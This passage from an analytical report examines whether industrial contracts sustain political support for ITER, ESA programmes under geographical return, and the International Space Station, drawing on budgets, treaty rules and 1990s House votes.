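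This probably describes individual firms well, but it is weaker as an explanation of the funding dispute because a lot of work remains. The department still expects to spend about $2.5 billion on hardware after 2026, roughly half of the lifetime total, although more than half of that $2.5 billion is a reserve for unexpected costs. Factories are now making heating, vacuum, cooling and diagnostic equipment, and in fiscal year 2025 the project awarded the largest contract for one of its heating systems. As some firms finish, others start, so support should move to new districts instead of disappearing.

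The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because Congress more than doubled the administration's request for the year in which the last solenoid modules were due to arrive in France. If funding does fall as deliveries are completed, the reason could be that a project with fewer parts to build needs less money. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to check whether legislators from districts with finished contracts stopped supporting ITER sooner than those from districts with active ones.

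### Another customer at home

The other explanation is that fusion work at home competes with ITER. *Department of Energy*, a chapter of the White House's 2027 budget, limits that domestic work to fusion technologies "that demonstrate performance". Between 2025 and the 2027 request, annual US funding for ITER would fall by $122.5 million, while funding for other fusion work would rise by $87.8 million, or 72% of ITER's cut. Most of that increase would go to partnerships with private companies, for which funding would rise from $71 million to $135 million.

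Some organisations with the most to lose over ITER are also well placed to receive this money. General Atomics hosts DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego on which the government is spending $97 million in 2026, more than half the ITER budget. If the company had to choose, it might well defend DIII-D first. Oak Ridge's funding for a new neutron research facility would rise from $52 million to $80 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The White House also proposed $1.2 billion for AI, to support seven supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, a laboratory in Illinois. A representative of Oak Ridge could therefore lose the argument over ITER and still secure a larger budget for the laboratory.

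The same request was more favorable to big machines in the United States than to ITER in France. It included increases of $45 million each for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York and a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab in Illinois. The comparison is loose because the projects are at different stages and cost overruns counted against ITER. Still, it is what one would expect if the government preferred projects whose money, jobs and finished product all stay in the United States.

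Smaller suppliers may be harder to compensate. Partnership money goes largely to companies designing fusion power plants, and those companies may not order from the workshop in Pennsylvania that made parts for ITER. Scientists would not be fully compensated either. The department estimated that its request would support 3,092 scientific jobs in fusion, down from 3,389 in 2026. A united fusion community would have had good reason to oppose the whole package.

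ITER has also become less attractive for a reason unrelated to contracts. In June 2026 the Department of Energy published a strategy that more than 800 scientists and engineers had helped to write, and that aims for fusion pilot plants and commercial power in the mid-2030s, as described in Xinhua's *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology* (2026). ITER will not run on its full fuel until 2039. If the pilot plants are anywhere near on time, their designers can learn from building ITER's parts but not from its most important experiments. (Fusion dates tend to slip, so ITER may yet come first.)

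Competition from domestic programmes seems to explain the administration's position better than finished contracts do. It explains Congress's position less well, because the House committee protected ITER at the expense of the new domestic funding.

### Russia stayed because nobody could easily remove it

Russia remained a member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while many other scientific partnerships between Russia and the West collapsed. That November, a ship left St Petersburg with the ring-shaped magnet that Russia was obliged to supply. The European Union exempted cooperation under the ITER Agreement from its ban on supporting Russian public bodies.

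Russia's continued membership should not be credited to pressure from domestic companies and workers. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, runs Russia's domestic agency and owns the institute that led work on the magnet. In the United States, private firms might press legislators, who might then press the administration. In Russia, the main contractor was already part of the state, and workers had no competitive election in which to punish the government for leaving.

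Two other features of ITER did more to keep Russia in. The agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member, so the partners could have removed Russia only by renegotiating the treaty or breaking it. They also needed Russia's parts, because replacing a half-delivered set of magnets, cables and electrical equipment would have delayed the project by years. In-kind contributions thus helped to keep Russia in by making its partners dependent on it. This effect is separate from creating supporters within the member country, and it works even in a dictatorship.

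Russia has stayed in ITER, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, when the existing agreement expired. Russia had supplied equipment to CERN too, but it was only an observer there, and CERN could run its machines without Russian help. The difference in legal status alone might explain the different outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the parts Russia supplied to ITER mattered.

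The agreement also gives members less to gain by withdrawing. Members other than the European host could not withdraw until 2017, when the agreement had been in force for ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. A government that wants to save money therefore has more reason to underfund the project than to withdraw, since underfunding cuts its spending immediately without a formal break. These rules could explain why no member has left since 2006, even if contracts had no effect.

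### Britain and Switzerland

Britain and Switzerland took part in ITER through Europe's membership, so neither had a seat of its own. Both dropped out because of disputes that had little to do with fusion.

British firms held ITER contracts, and Britain's laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, hosted JET, then the largest operating fusion experiment in Europe. The government still left Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, as part of leaving the European Union, despite warnings from the nuclear industry. One reason was that ministers had promised to end the European Court of Justice's authority over Britain, and staying in Euratom would have kept it in place. The fusion contracts mattered little compared with this issue.

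The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for Britain to rejoin Fusion for Energy. A dispute over Northern Ireland then delayed Britain's participation in all the European research programmes for more than two years. When the two sides settled in September 2023, Britain joined the general research programme, Horizon Europe, but declined to return to Euratom's research programme and ITER. Instead, it promised up to £650 million for fusion at home until 2027, and said the British fusion sector preferred this.

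If that is accurate, the constituency that ITER's contracts had helped to build ended up supporting the exit. This would be the clearest known case of a domestic programme drawing support away from an international one. But the claim came from the government that had made the decision, and the biggest organisation in the sector, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, is a public body. The choice in 2023 also differed from the one in 2017. By 2023, British firms had spent almost three years outside, ITER was heading for another long delay, and the sector was comparing money it could have immediately with contracts it would have to win again.

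Switzerland's absence began in 2021. Its government walked out of talks on a general treaty with the European Union that May, and the EU responded by keeping the country out of its research programmes. Swiss universities campaigned hard to get back in, and in 2022 they joined British institutions in Stick to Science, a public appeal for access to Horizon Europe. Fusion was a minor part of what they wanted, even though Lausanne has a large fusion laboratory.

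Switzerland returned to ITER through Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026, under an agreement covering several European programmes. The agreement was part of a broader settlement on trade, migration and Swiss payments to the EU. Scientists probably helped by making exclusion harder for the Swiss government to accept. But they had been arguing against it since 2021, and succeeded only when Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU improved.

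### Europe's own contracts

Europe has by far the largest set of contracts, but they can't be used to test whether contracts prevent withdrawal, because Europe, as the host, is the only member the agreement doesn't allow to leave. The contracts might still help keep European money coming. In a 2018 study for the European Commission, the consultancies Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics estimated that ITER spending had generated almost €4.8 billion in economic output and 34,000 job-years in the EU between 2008 and 2017. That is an average of about 3,400 jobs over the ten years.

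Those are gross figures, so they don't subtract what the same money would have produced elsewhere, but legislators in the model of Weingast and colleagues don't subtract it either. Even so, 3,400 jobs is very few for a union of more than 400 million people, unless the jobs are concentrated in places with influence over the budget.

Fusion for Energy awards contracts by competition, and no EU country is guaranteed a share in proportion to what it pays. Countries whose firms win little work have kept contributing through the common EU budget, where ITER is a small item that no national parliament votes on separately.

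## How does the European Space Agency return money to national industry?

ESA's 1975 convention guarantees each member country's firms a share of the work that matches the country's contribution. Most ESA members are also EU countries, which help pay for ITER without such a guarantee.

### Mandatory and optional programmes

ESA needs such a guarantee more than most because of how it raises money. Every member pays for the mandatory activities, chiefly the science programme, in proportion to the size of its economy. According to ESA, these make up about 20% of members' payments. The other 80% goes to optional programmes, such as rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications. Each government decides which of these to join and how much to "subscribe". Ministers make most of these decisions at a meeting roughly every three years, most recently in Bremen in November 2025.

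ITER's members agreed their shares once, in 2006, whereas ESA has to persuade its members to fund each programme again at every ministerial meeting. A government can subscribe nothing to a new rocket without leaving ESA or breaking a commitment, but the programme is still left short of money.

### The return coefficient

ESA measures geographical return with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of weighted contract value ÷ country's share of contributions

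A coefficient of 1 means exact balance, which is the convention's ideal for every member.

Suppose a country pays 10% of all contributions, and its firms win €80 million of the €900 million in weighted contracts. Its share of the contracts is 80/900, or 8.9%, so its coefficient is 8.9/10, or 0.89. Its firms would have needed €90 million for exact balance, €10 million more than they won.

The coefficient leaves out what ESA spends on its own staff and running costs. If the members had paid in €1,000 million to fund those €900 million of contracts, this country would have paid €100 million and got €80 million back. Even with a coefficient of 1, it would get back only €90 million. This corresponds to an h of 0.9 in the 435-district example.

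The contracts are "weighted" because members care about what kind of work they get. ESA's council sets weights according to technological interest, and a large contract can have more than one, according to the text of the convention hosted online by Japan's space agency, JAXA. Suppose satellite electronics had a weight of 1 and construction work a weight of 0.5. A €20 million contract split equally between them would count as €15 million. A country whose firms mostly do construction work could get all its money back and still have a claim to more work. ITER's negotiators were also concerned about the kind of work members got when they gave nearly every member a share of the magnets to make.

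The coefficient compares shares that add up to 100%, so a surplus for one country means a shortfall for others. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"* puts the actual return at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. This can't be the convention's coefficient, because the members can't all be below average. The figure may compare contracts with members' full payments, before ESA deducts its own costs.

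### How ESA and its bidders make the numbers fit

ESA recalculates the coefficients every quarter and adds up the results over many years, so it can make up a country's shortfall from one year in later years. If the country in the example again pays 10% and ESA places another €900 million of contracts, its firms will need €100 million of them to catch up. Firms in other countries will together get €10 million less than their usual share.

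ESA can steer work towards a country by restricting who may bid. Its invitations to tender often specify the nationalities of the companies allowed in a team. Even without such a restriction, bidders know they need a team whose nationalities match the programme's funding.

Suppose ESA wants a €100 million satellite, and Germany pays for 50% of the programme, Italy 30%, Belgium 18% and Portugal 2%. A German company that wants to lead the project has to give about €30 million of the work to Italian firms, €18 million to Belgian firms and €2 million to Portuguese firms. Its usual supplier of onboard computers is German and charges €10 million, but the team is still short of Italian work, so the company hires an Italian firm that charges €12 million. A whole instrument would give Portugal several times its share, so the company takes a €2 million software task out of a Belgian firm's job and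 gives it to a Portuguese firm. The bid now meets the required shares, but choosing the Italian computer has added 2% to the price, and engineers in two countries have to agree on how the software will work.

ESA also calculates the return for each programme separately, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. This leaves many small accounts to balance. RAND Europe's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025) counted about 98 programme lines in Britain's ESA spending alone.

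ESA audits companies' nationality to stop firms from exploiting these rules by opening an office in a country with a low return and doing the work in their home country. Its auditors look at where a company has its registered office, management and research centres, and where it will do the work. They give most weight to where the company adds value.

A government can also push for a better return. Britain had built up a large deficit by mid-2020, and in 2022 the UK Space Agency and ESA began a joint effort to reduce it. They ran workshops on writing bids, gave British firms advance notice of tenders and put €3.4 million into centres for start-ups. By the end of 2024, Britain's coefficient was 0.99 and its deficit was €41 million. RAND Europe gives the joint effort part of the credit, but how much is hard to determine because a single contract can make a big difference. In 2024, for example,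 the British arm of Airbus won a €47 million contract, larger than the remaining deficit, for Vigil, a satellite that will watch the Sun.

### Earlier quarrels over returns

ESA replaced two organisations that began work in 1964. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) built scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) tried to build a rocket called Europa. In *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, ESA traces its principle of "fair return" to both.

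The return rule was supposed to prevent quarrels like the one in ESRO, where Italy complained that its firms were winning too little work. In 1968 Italy refused to help pay for two science satellites, and the other members later went ahead with one of them on their own.

ELDO's history supports the rule less well. Its members divided the Europa rocket by country, with Britain building the first stage, France the second and Germany the third, so British factories stood to lose a lot of work if Britain left. Yet in 1966 the British government threatened to leave because of the rising cost, and it stayed only after its partners cut its share of the cost from about 39% to 27%. Two years later it announced that it would stop paying for new work, and Europa never put a satellite into orbit.

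ESA's founders kept the idea of fair return and added optional programmes, which let a government stay out of a project without leaving the agency. A British government that disliked a rocket, for example, no longer needed to threaten to leave. No member has left ESA since 1975, but it is hard to separate the effect of fair return from that of optional programmes.

The rule has changed several times since. From 1997, ESA's main requirement was that each country reach a minimum coefficient, for example 0.98, by the end of a set period. Complaints about rigidity go back almost as far. In a late-1990s resolution, ESA's ministers already wanted a procurement system in which "fixed expectations" would play a less dominant role.

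### Do governments pay more because of the rule?

Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the space industry's trade association, calls the geographical return rule a guarantee of public funding that would be hard to replace. Finance ministers are more willing to pay for a European satellite if they know most of the money will go to their own country's industry. Without the rule, a country with a small space industry might pay for years and see all the contracts go to France and Germany.

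Ministers increased their subscriptions from about €14.5 billion in 2019 to €16.9 billion in 2022 and €22.3 billion in 2025. The last increase was about 31%, according to *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025), by ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher. Agence Europe's *ESA Member States agree on a three-year budget of €22.3 billion* reports that the increase was about 17% after inflation and that the total slightly exceeded the €22.2 billion ESA had requested.

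But the rule applied at all three meetings, so it can't explain why governments gave so much more at the last one. The war in Ukraine and doubts about the United States are more likely reasons. At Bremen, Germany's space minister, Dorothee Bär, said that Europe must be able to speak to NASA "as equals", and ministers backed a new programme of satellites for use in crises.

A guaranteed return is also not enough to make governments want a programme. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the official record of the meeting, shows that ESA sought €3,773 million for the exploration programme and ended up €797 million short. For one part of the crisis programme, which offered the same return, ESA sought €100 million and got €167 million, a third of it from Poland.

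The rule's influence is easier to see in which projects governments fund. Britain pays for about 60% of Vigil, whose main contractor is Airbus UK. Spain paid the entire €325 million for one cluster of Earth-observation satellites.

The Spanish case also suggests that some of the €22.3 billion total may not be money that governments were persuaded to share. When one country pays for a whole project and expects its own firms to build it, ESA is managing something close to a national programme. Spain might have spent that money at home anyway. If so, the return rule brings money into ESA's accounts without adding much to what Europe spends on space. The arrangement may still be useful, since ESA's engineers supervise the work and the satellites have to fit a common system.

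Another limit is that the rule gives a country's firms a shared interest in its total subscription but seems to do little to protect any one project from cuts by its own sponsors. TRUTHS, a planned satellite for measuring the climate, was one of Britain's priorities at the 2022 meeting, but in 2025 Britain moved about €78 million from it to other Earth-observation programmes. British industry as a whole had little reason to object, because its claim to contracts followed the money.

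A better test would compare members over several ministerial meetings to see whether those with low return coefficients then subscribed less than others. Britain provides one piece of evidence against such a link. In November 2022, while it still had a return deficit, it raised its subscription by 14%, from €1,655 million to €1,892 million. However, its share of the total slipped from 11.4% to 11.2%, and the joint effort to win more contracts had already begun, which may have reassured ministers.

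### What Britain found when it checked

The British evaluation is the most detailed recent attempt by a member to find out what its ESA contracts are worth. The UK Space Agency commissioned it from RAND Europe and the polling company Ipsos, which published the results in 2025.

The evaluators estimated how much faster firms grew because of ESA contracts by comparing firms that already had contracts with firms that won them later. The usual method is to compare contractors with similar firms that have no contracts, but the space industry is too small to have enough of those. If one company won its first contract in 2014 and another in 2019, the second company's growth between those years gives an idea of how the first would have grown without its contract.

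By this method, £1 million of ESA contracts raised a firm's turnover by an average of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.1% to 10.3%. Employment rose by 3.3%. The effect on jobs peaked after three or four years and was no longer statistically significant after nine. The evaluators estimated that each £1 of public money brought the British economy £7.49.

The method can wrongly attribute a firm's growth to its first ESA contract. The firm may have won the contract because it had just hired good engineers and was already about to grow. The headline ratio also depends heavily on which benefits evaluators count. A 2022 evaluation estimated a return of £11.80 per £1, but most of that came from benefits spreading to other firms at no stated date, and only about £2.50 fell between 2020 and 2036.

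A minister can use the £7.49 figure to defend the ESA budget even if it is not exactly right. It is less clear who would help, because most British members of parliament represent places that receive little ESA money. British organisations had contracts worth €3.4 billion in ESA's records, mostly since 2012, but firms based in the East of England, the South East and London received 82% of the value. Wales received 0.5% and Northern Ireland 0.4%. (ESA records where a company has its headquarters, so some of the work may take place elsewhere.) Geographical return spreads contracts among countries but does not spread them within each country.

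The evaluation also shows that ESA competes with domestic programmes for government money, as ITER does in the United States. The UK Space Agency spends 70% to 75% of its budget on ESA. Britain's National Audit Office reported calls for a stronger national programme and for moving some money from ESA to domestic projects when it reviewed the country's space strategy. A coefficient of 0.99 is a weak argument against moving the money, because almost all the spending in a national programme could go to British firms.

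### The case against the rule

The satellite example above shows why critics think the system adds costs. Bidders choose some partners for their nationality instead of their price or skill. They also divide work to match national shares, and each division adds a contract and an interface to manage. A country with money to spend but no maker of onboard computers may set one up, even if Europe already has enough. Assembling a team also takes time that competitors elsewhere can spend on engineering.

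The best-known critic is Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report for the EU on competitiveness argued that Europe's rocket programmes had failed to respond to new technology. As quoted in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, he blamed complex decision-making, the geographical return principle and the lack of a rule favouring European suppliers. So he wanted governments to keep supporting home industry, but to count all of Europe as home rather than each of twenty-three countries separately.

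France has pressed hardest for change. At Bremen its space minister, Philippe Baptiste, said Europe must "shed our naivety" about geographical return, according to SpaceNews' *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025* (2025). He may be right, but France has the largest rocket industry in Europe and would probably win more work under open competition. Countries with small industries have an interest in keeping geographical return.

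Critics of geographical return mainly cite rockets. Ariane 6, Europe's current large launcher, first flew in July 2024, four years late. By then, the American company SpaceX was making most of its own parts and reusing its boosters. But ESA also developed Ariane 5 under geographical return, and that rocket was among the commercial market leaders in the 2000s, so the rule alone can't explain why Ariane 6 struggled. The rule may have been tolerable until a faster competitor made it a serious handicap, which is close to what Draghi argued.

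ESA and the industry accept part of the criticism. Eurospace concedes that the rule brings "inevitable fragmentation" and a heavy system of controls, but credits it with creating the European space industry. Géraldine Naja, then ESA's director of commercialisation, told SpaceNews in June 2024 that geographical return had helped build "a very strong supply chain in Europe". Fragmentation also has other sources. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes separate recommendations on fragmented institutions, finance and industry. Abolishing geographical return would directly address only industrial fragmentation.

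Whether the rule is worth keeping depends mainly on how much governments would cut their subscriptions without it. If the rule makes everything 10% more expensive, scrapping it would let Europe buy more if subscriptions then fell by 5%, but much less if they fell by 30%. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, so both sides argue largely from experience.

### Choosing the winner first

Normally, governments subscribe first, and ESA then places contracts to match. ESA has been trying a reform in which companies compete first, with whatever partners they choose. ESA picks the winners and then asks governments to pay in line with where the work will go. It has called this both "fair contribution" and "fair return". The second name is confusing because it was also an old name for geographical return.

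The reform adjusts the denominator of the coefficient, a country's share of contributions, instead of the numerator, its share of contracts. The country in the earlier example had 8.9% of the contracts and paid 10% of the contributions. The old approach is to find its firms another €10 million of work, while the new one is to lower its contribution to 8.9%. Both bring the coefficient to 1, but the new approach lets the bidder keep its preferred suppliers.

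If one country's contribution to an optional programme falls, another's has to rise, but ESA can't force any government to pay more. A country whose firms lost the competition may see no reason to pay at all.

In June 2024, after a debate that Aschbacher described as intense, ESA's members took what officials called a "first step" towards more flexibility. That December, a "Tiger Team" of officials and industry representatives recommended keeping the fair-return principle and simplifying its use, partly by reducing the number of separate accounts to balance. *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (Advanced Television, 2024) reported that ESA would apply the new approach to launch contracts first and satellites later.

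### The launcher trial

The trial is the European Launcher Challenge, in which ESA supports private companies developing small rockets. In July 2025 ESA shortlisted five companies. It then asked their home governments whether they would pay, and ministers committed €902 million in Bremen that November. In August 2026 ESA signed the first three contracts, according to ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026).

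| Company | Home government (€ million) | Other governments (€ million) | Contract by August 2026 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | 176.9 | 28.8 | 197.8 |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg (Germany) | 180.5 | 10.0 | 186.9 |
| MaiaSpace (France) | 179.0 | 5.2 | Not yet signed |
| PLD Space (Spain) | 169.0 | 0.1 | 158.9 |
| Orbex (Britain) | 21.7 | 13.2 | None |

At Bremen, governments assigned €784 million to particular companies, and 93% of it went to companies from the paying country. Much of the rest went to foreign companies with work in the paying country. Norway put €25 million into Isar, which launches from Norway, and Britain put €10 million into Rocket Factory Augsburg, which plans to launch from Scotland.

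Once ESA stopped requiring companies to spread their work across Europe, nearly every government paid for its own rocket. ESA had made this more likely by approaching the home governments first, and launchers attract more national pride than parts such as thermal blankets. The result might be different for scientific satellites. Still, the rocket funding fits the view that governments pay for space largely to support their own firms, and that they will do so with or without a formula.

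The trial raised plenty of money, and Aschbacher called it "heavily oversubscribed", as quoted in ISS Tracker's *Orbex trails other European Launcher Challenge companies as U.K. delays funding decision*. It also left each company dependent on one government for money. Britain subscribed €144 million but put off deciding how to use €112 million of it, which left Orbex with far less than its rivals. By March 2026 one of the five companies had gone out of business, evidently Orbex, since ESA was still dealing with the other four in August. Almost €140 million then had no settled use, because governments had either promised it to the failed company or never assigned it, according to ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo*. Under the older system, ESA could have looked for other British firms to do the work.

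It is too early to tell whether the freedom to choose partners makes the rockets cheaper. The companies receive money as they reach milestones, and each must reach orbit for the first time before 2028.

### What members had decided by late 2026

ESA had planned for ministers to vote at Bremen on a revised policy for all its programmes. Two weeks after the meeting, Aschbacher still described updating the procurement and return rules as future work. At a forum with industry in September 2026, he listed "de-bureaucratisation and de-fragmentation" among his aims (ESA, 2026). The published outcomes of the October council meeting include no decision on geographical return (ESA, 2026). Ministers meet again in Rome on 15 December, mainly to discuss exploration, and the next full round of subscriptions is due in 2028.

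Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to merge their satellite businesses. Aschbacher has said that ESA will take the merger into account in its industrial policy (Agence Europe, *According to Josef Aschbacher, merger of satellite divisions*). The merged company would have factories in several of ESA's largest contributors. It could satisfy much of the return rule by moving work between its own sites, which smaller bidders can't do.

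## Did contracts keep the International Space Station alive?

In the 1990s the US House of Representatives voted almost every year on whether to stop funding a space station. These public votes, held under two presidents and through several changes to the project, allow a comparison between members who had station contracts in their districts and members who did not. ITER and ESA have no similar record, so the station is a better case for studying how contracts affect votes.

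In January 1984, President Reagan told NASA to build the station, which NASA estimated would cost $8 billion. NASA called it Freedom until 1993, when the Clinton administration shrank the design, brought in Russia, and the project became the International Space Station. The first part reached orbit in late 1998.

### Four centres and four contractors

NASA does most of its engineering at field centres, and to win approval for the station it had promised all eight a role. *Space Station*, a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall centre in Alabama, describes the bargaining that followed. Some managers at Marshall thought they had already agreed with the Johnson Space Center in Houston on how to split the main work. But the Lewis Research Center in Cleveland wanted the power system, and some of Ohio's members of Congress threatened to withhold support for the station unless Lewis got an acceptable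 share. Lewis got the power system and the Goddard centre in Maryland got the unmanned parts, which left NASA with four "work packages" to coordinate.

The chapter suggests that the Lewis decision may have been "the single greatest mistake in the program". The decision added another main contractor, so more people had to agree to every change. NASA made this worse by dividing the work by system, so that one centre's equipment ran through another centre's modules. ITER later had the same trouble with interfaces.

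NASA chose the main contractors in December 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Names Space Station Contractors* listed the initial values:

| Managing centre | Contractor | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Texas | McDonnell Douglas | Frame, propulsion, navigation, airlocks | $1.9 billion |
| Lewis, Ohio | Rocketdyne | Power system | $1.6 billion |
| Goddard, Maryland | General Electric | Satellite servicing, robotics | $0.8 billion |
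| Marshall, Alabama | Boeing | Modules | $0.75 billion |

A single contract could give two states a stake in the station. NASA's center in Ohio managed the power system, which Rocketdyne built in California. McDonnell Douglas reported to NASA's center in Houston and, according to GAO in 1992, worked on the station's frame in Huntington Beach, California.

NASA expected the contracts to provide 12,000 jobs "spread all over the United States", though its own breakdown put most of them in California, Texas, Alabama and Pennsylvania. Later job figures are hard to reconcile with this one. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station Vote by House a Boon to Aerospace Firms* reported 15,000 jobs directly related to the station in Los Angeles County alone. Two years later the same newspaper reported a little over 4,000 station workers in all of California. The 1991 figure may have included work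 on other space programmes.

The Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1992) reported that David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat who wanted to end the project, called it "a flying pork machine" and said NASA had put contracts in a majority of congressional districts. Many of those contracts must have been small. NASA told New York's representatives in 1993 that the station brought their state $19.4 million and 153 jobs, or about five jobs for each of the state's 31 districts. AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) includes a speech by Charles Schumer, then one of those representatives, who read the figures on the House floor as a reason to vote against the "boondoggle", since each job cost taxpayers $126,666.

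### How the partners paid

Europe, Japan and Canada joined in the 1980s and contributed mainly hardware rather than money. Europe and Japan each built a laboratory module. Canada supplied robotics, and *Introduction to Space Station Freedom*, a NASA summary, lists these as a mobile servicing centre, a "dextrous manipulator" and a maintenance depot. In 1998 the partner governments signed an agreement to keep payments between them to a minimum and to barter where they could.

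NASA launched Europe's laboratory, Columbus, on the space shuttle. Instead of paying NASA for the launch, ESA had Italian industry build two connecting modules for NASA's part of the station.

The partners also share the cost of running the station. Outside the Russian segment, Japan is responsible for 12.8% of common costs, Europe for 8.3% and Canada for 2.3%. Europe covered its share with five cargo flights between 2008 and 2014, and then by supplying the propulsion and power module for Orion, NASA's Moon capsule, which Airbus assembles in Bremen. Japan flew nine cargo ships between 2009 and 2020. A European or Japanese minister could therefore tell taxpayers that nearly all the money went to factories at home.

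None of the three partners has left, although the agreement lets a partner withdraw with a year's notice. Barter may have helped keep them in, but a government with a laboratory in orbit has an obvious reason to stay even without barter, because it would have to leave the laboratory behind.

Barter also did not stop the United States from delivering less than its partners expected. In the early 2000s the Bush administration cancelled a crew return vehicle, dropped the habitation module and cut the planned crew by more than half, according to a critique on SpaceRef. The leading member had underfunded the project, which left the partners' laboratories with fewer astronauts to work in them. Boeing had held the contract for the habitation module in Huntsville, Alabama. The state's representatives were among the station's firmest supporters and could protect it as a whole, but they could not save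 the module.

### The votes

| Vote | To keep the station | To end it | Share voting to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 240 | 173 | 42% |
| 1992 | 237 | 181 | 43% |
| 23 June 1993 | 216 | 215 | 50% |
| 28 June 1993 | 220 | 196 | 47% |
| June 1994 | 278 | 155 | 36% |
| 1996 | 269 | 146 | 35% |
| 1997 | 305 | 112 | 27% |
| July 1998 | 323 | 109 | 25% |
| 1999 | 298 | 121 | 29% |
| 2000 | 325 | 98 | 23% |

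The counts from 1996 on come from SpaceRef's *Rep. Dave Weldon-R (FL15) Leads Defeat of Cut to ISS* (2000).

In 1991 a House spending panel removed the space station's funding, and the full House restored it. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Fought to Save Space Station* reported that California and Texas supplied 56 of the votes for the station. That was 78% of the two states' 72 seats, compared with about 51% of seats elsewhere. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, and Norman Mineta helped count votes for the station. Gephardt came from St Louis, where McDonnell Douglas had its headquarters, and Mineta's district around San Jose depended on high-technology jobs. Both were Democrats who usually fought President Bush over spending, so local industry is a more convincing explanation for their support than it would be for a Republican who liked the president and the space programme.

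Opponents on the Appropriations Committee also used local projects as leverage by warning colleagues that a vote for the station could endanger theirs.

Two years later, on 23 June 1993, the station survived in the House by one vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993), members from Alabama, Florida and Texas backed it almost unanimously, but 18 of California's 52 voted to end it. One of the 18 was Anthony Beilenson, a Democrat with many station workers in his district. Vice President Al Gore had lobbied him in person that day, but Beilenson said he did not think the station "a wise expenditure of taxes at this time".

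Because the margin was one vote, anything that changed a single member's vote decided the result, including contracts, Gore's visit and the more than 100 phone calls that NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, made in the 36 hours before the vote. Weinzierl and Sarang (2021), in *The International Space Station, Principal-Agent Problems, and NASA's Quest to keep Humans*, credit this vote with saving the programme. That slightly overstates its importance, since the Senate could have revived the station, as it had revived the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, the year before.

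The House voted again five days later, this time on the station's funding, and the margin grew to 24. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions absences at an unusual Monday session and Goldin's phone calls as possible reasons. The station gained only four votes, while its opponents lost 19, so absences probably mattered more than persuasion.

### Where the opponents came from in 1994

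The next June the station won by 123 votes. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) names everyone who voted to end it, so one can sort them by state:

| State | Link to the station | Seats | Votes to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Florida, Texas | NASA centres and much of the work | 60 | 0 |
| California | Two of the original main contractors | 52 | 11 |
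| Ohio | Managed the power system | 19 | 6 |
| New York | 153 jobs in 1993 | 31 | 16 |

Across the House, 36% of those voting wanted to end the station. At that rate, Alabama, Florida and Texas would have produced about 21 opponents, and they produced none. New York, with hardly any station jobs, was well above the average. This is roughly what one would expect if large contracts won votes and small ones didn't, although states that attract space contracts may also elect people who like space and defence spending. (Statistical studies of individual votes try to separate the two.)

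NASA had complicated the whole programme to satisfy Ohio's delegation, but ten years later nearly a third of that delegation voted to end the station, only a slightly smaller share than in the House as a whole. Ohio managed a contract whose factory was in California, which may not have created much support for the station. Washington state, the home of Boeing, split five to three in favour, also close to the average, but Boeing built its modules in Alabama.

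### What changed between 1993 and 1994

Contracts can't explain why the station gained 62 votes in a year, because they didn't grow and probably shrank. Clinton's redesign called for cutting the station's government and contractor workforces by 30%, according to AIP. In August 1993 NASA made Boeing the only main contractor and demoted McDonnell Douglas and Rocketdyne's parent company to subcontractors. The Los Angeles Times' *New Layoffs Loom at McDonnell O.C. Division* (1993) described anxious workers at Huntington Beach waiting to hear who would lose their jobs.

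California had more to complain about than most states, but its House members' votes to end the station fell from 18 to 11, a drop of 39%, compared with 27% in the rest of the House. Beilenson was among those who changed sides. The threat of losing work may have made some of the state's members keener to save what remained, but that would not explain why members with no station work also changed sides.

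Contracts therefore seem to have supplied a fairly steady block of support, while something else determined how many other members voted for the station. The station needed that block to survive in June 1993. By 1994 it could have survived without much of that support. If all 60 members from Alabama, Florida and Texas had voted the other way, the station would still have survived by 218 to 215.

The agreement with Russia fits the timing of the change, because it came in December 1993, between the 1993 and 1994 votes. The White House began to present the station as a tool of diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). That gave members a reason to support it even if nobody in their district made any part of it. AIP also credited the redesign and cost-cutting. Clinton had already chosen a smaller station before the project survived by one vote, so the smaller design can't explain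 the change by itself. But some members were waiting to see whether NASA would carry out the reforms. Louis Stokes of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, had said in June 1993 that his support depended on immediate changes in management. By the following summer, NASA had made the biggest of those changes.

The White House lobbied heavily in 1991, 1993 and 1994, which probably helped each time but explains the size of the swing less well. In 1991 President Bush lobbied members at a barbecue, and Vice President Quayle telephoned them from Bonn, Warsaw and Prague. Goldin and Gore seem to have tried just as hard in 1993 and nearly lost.

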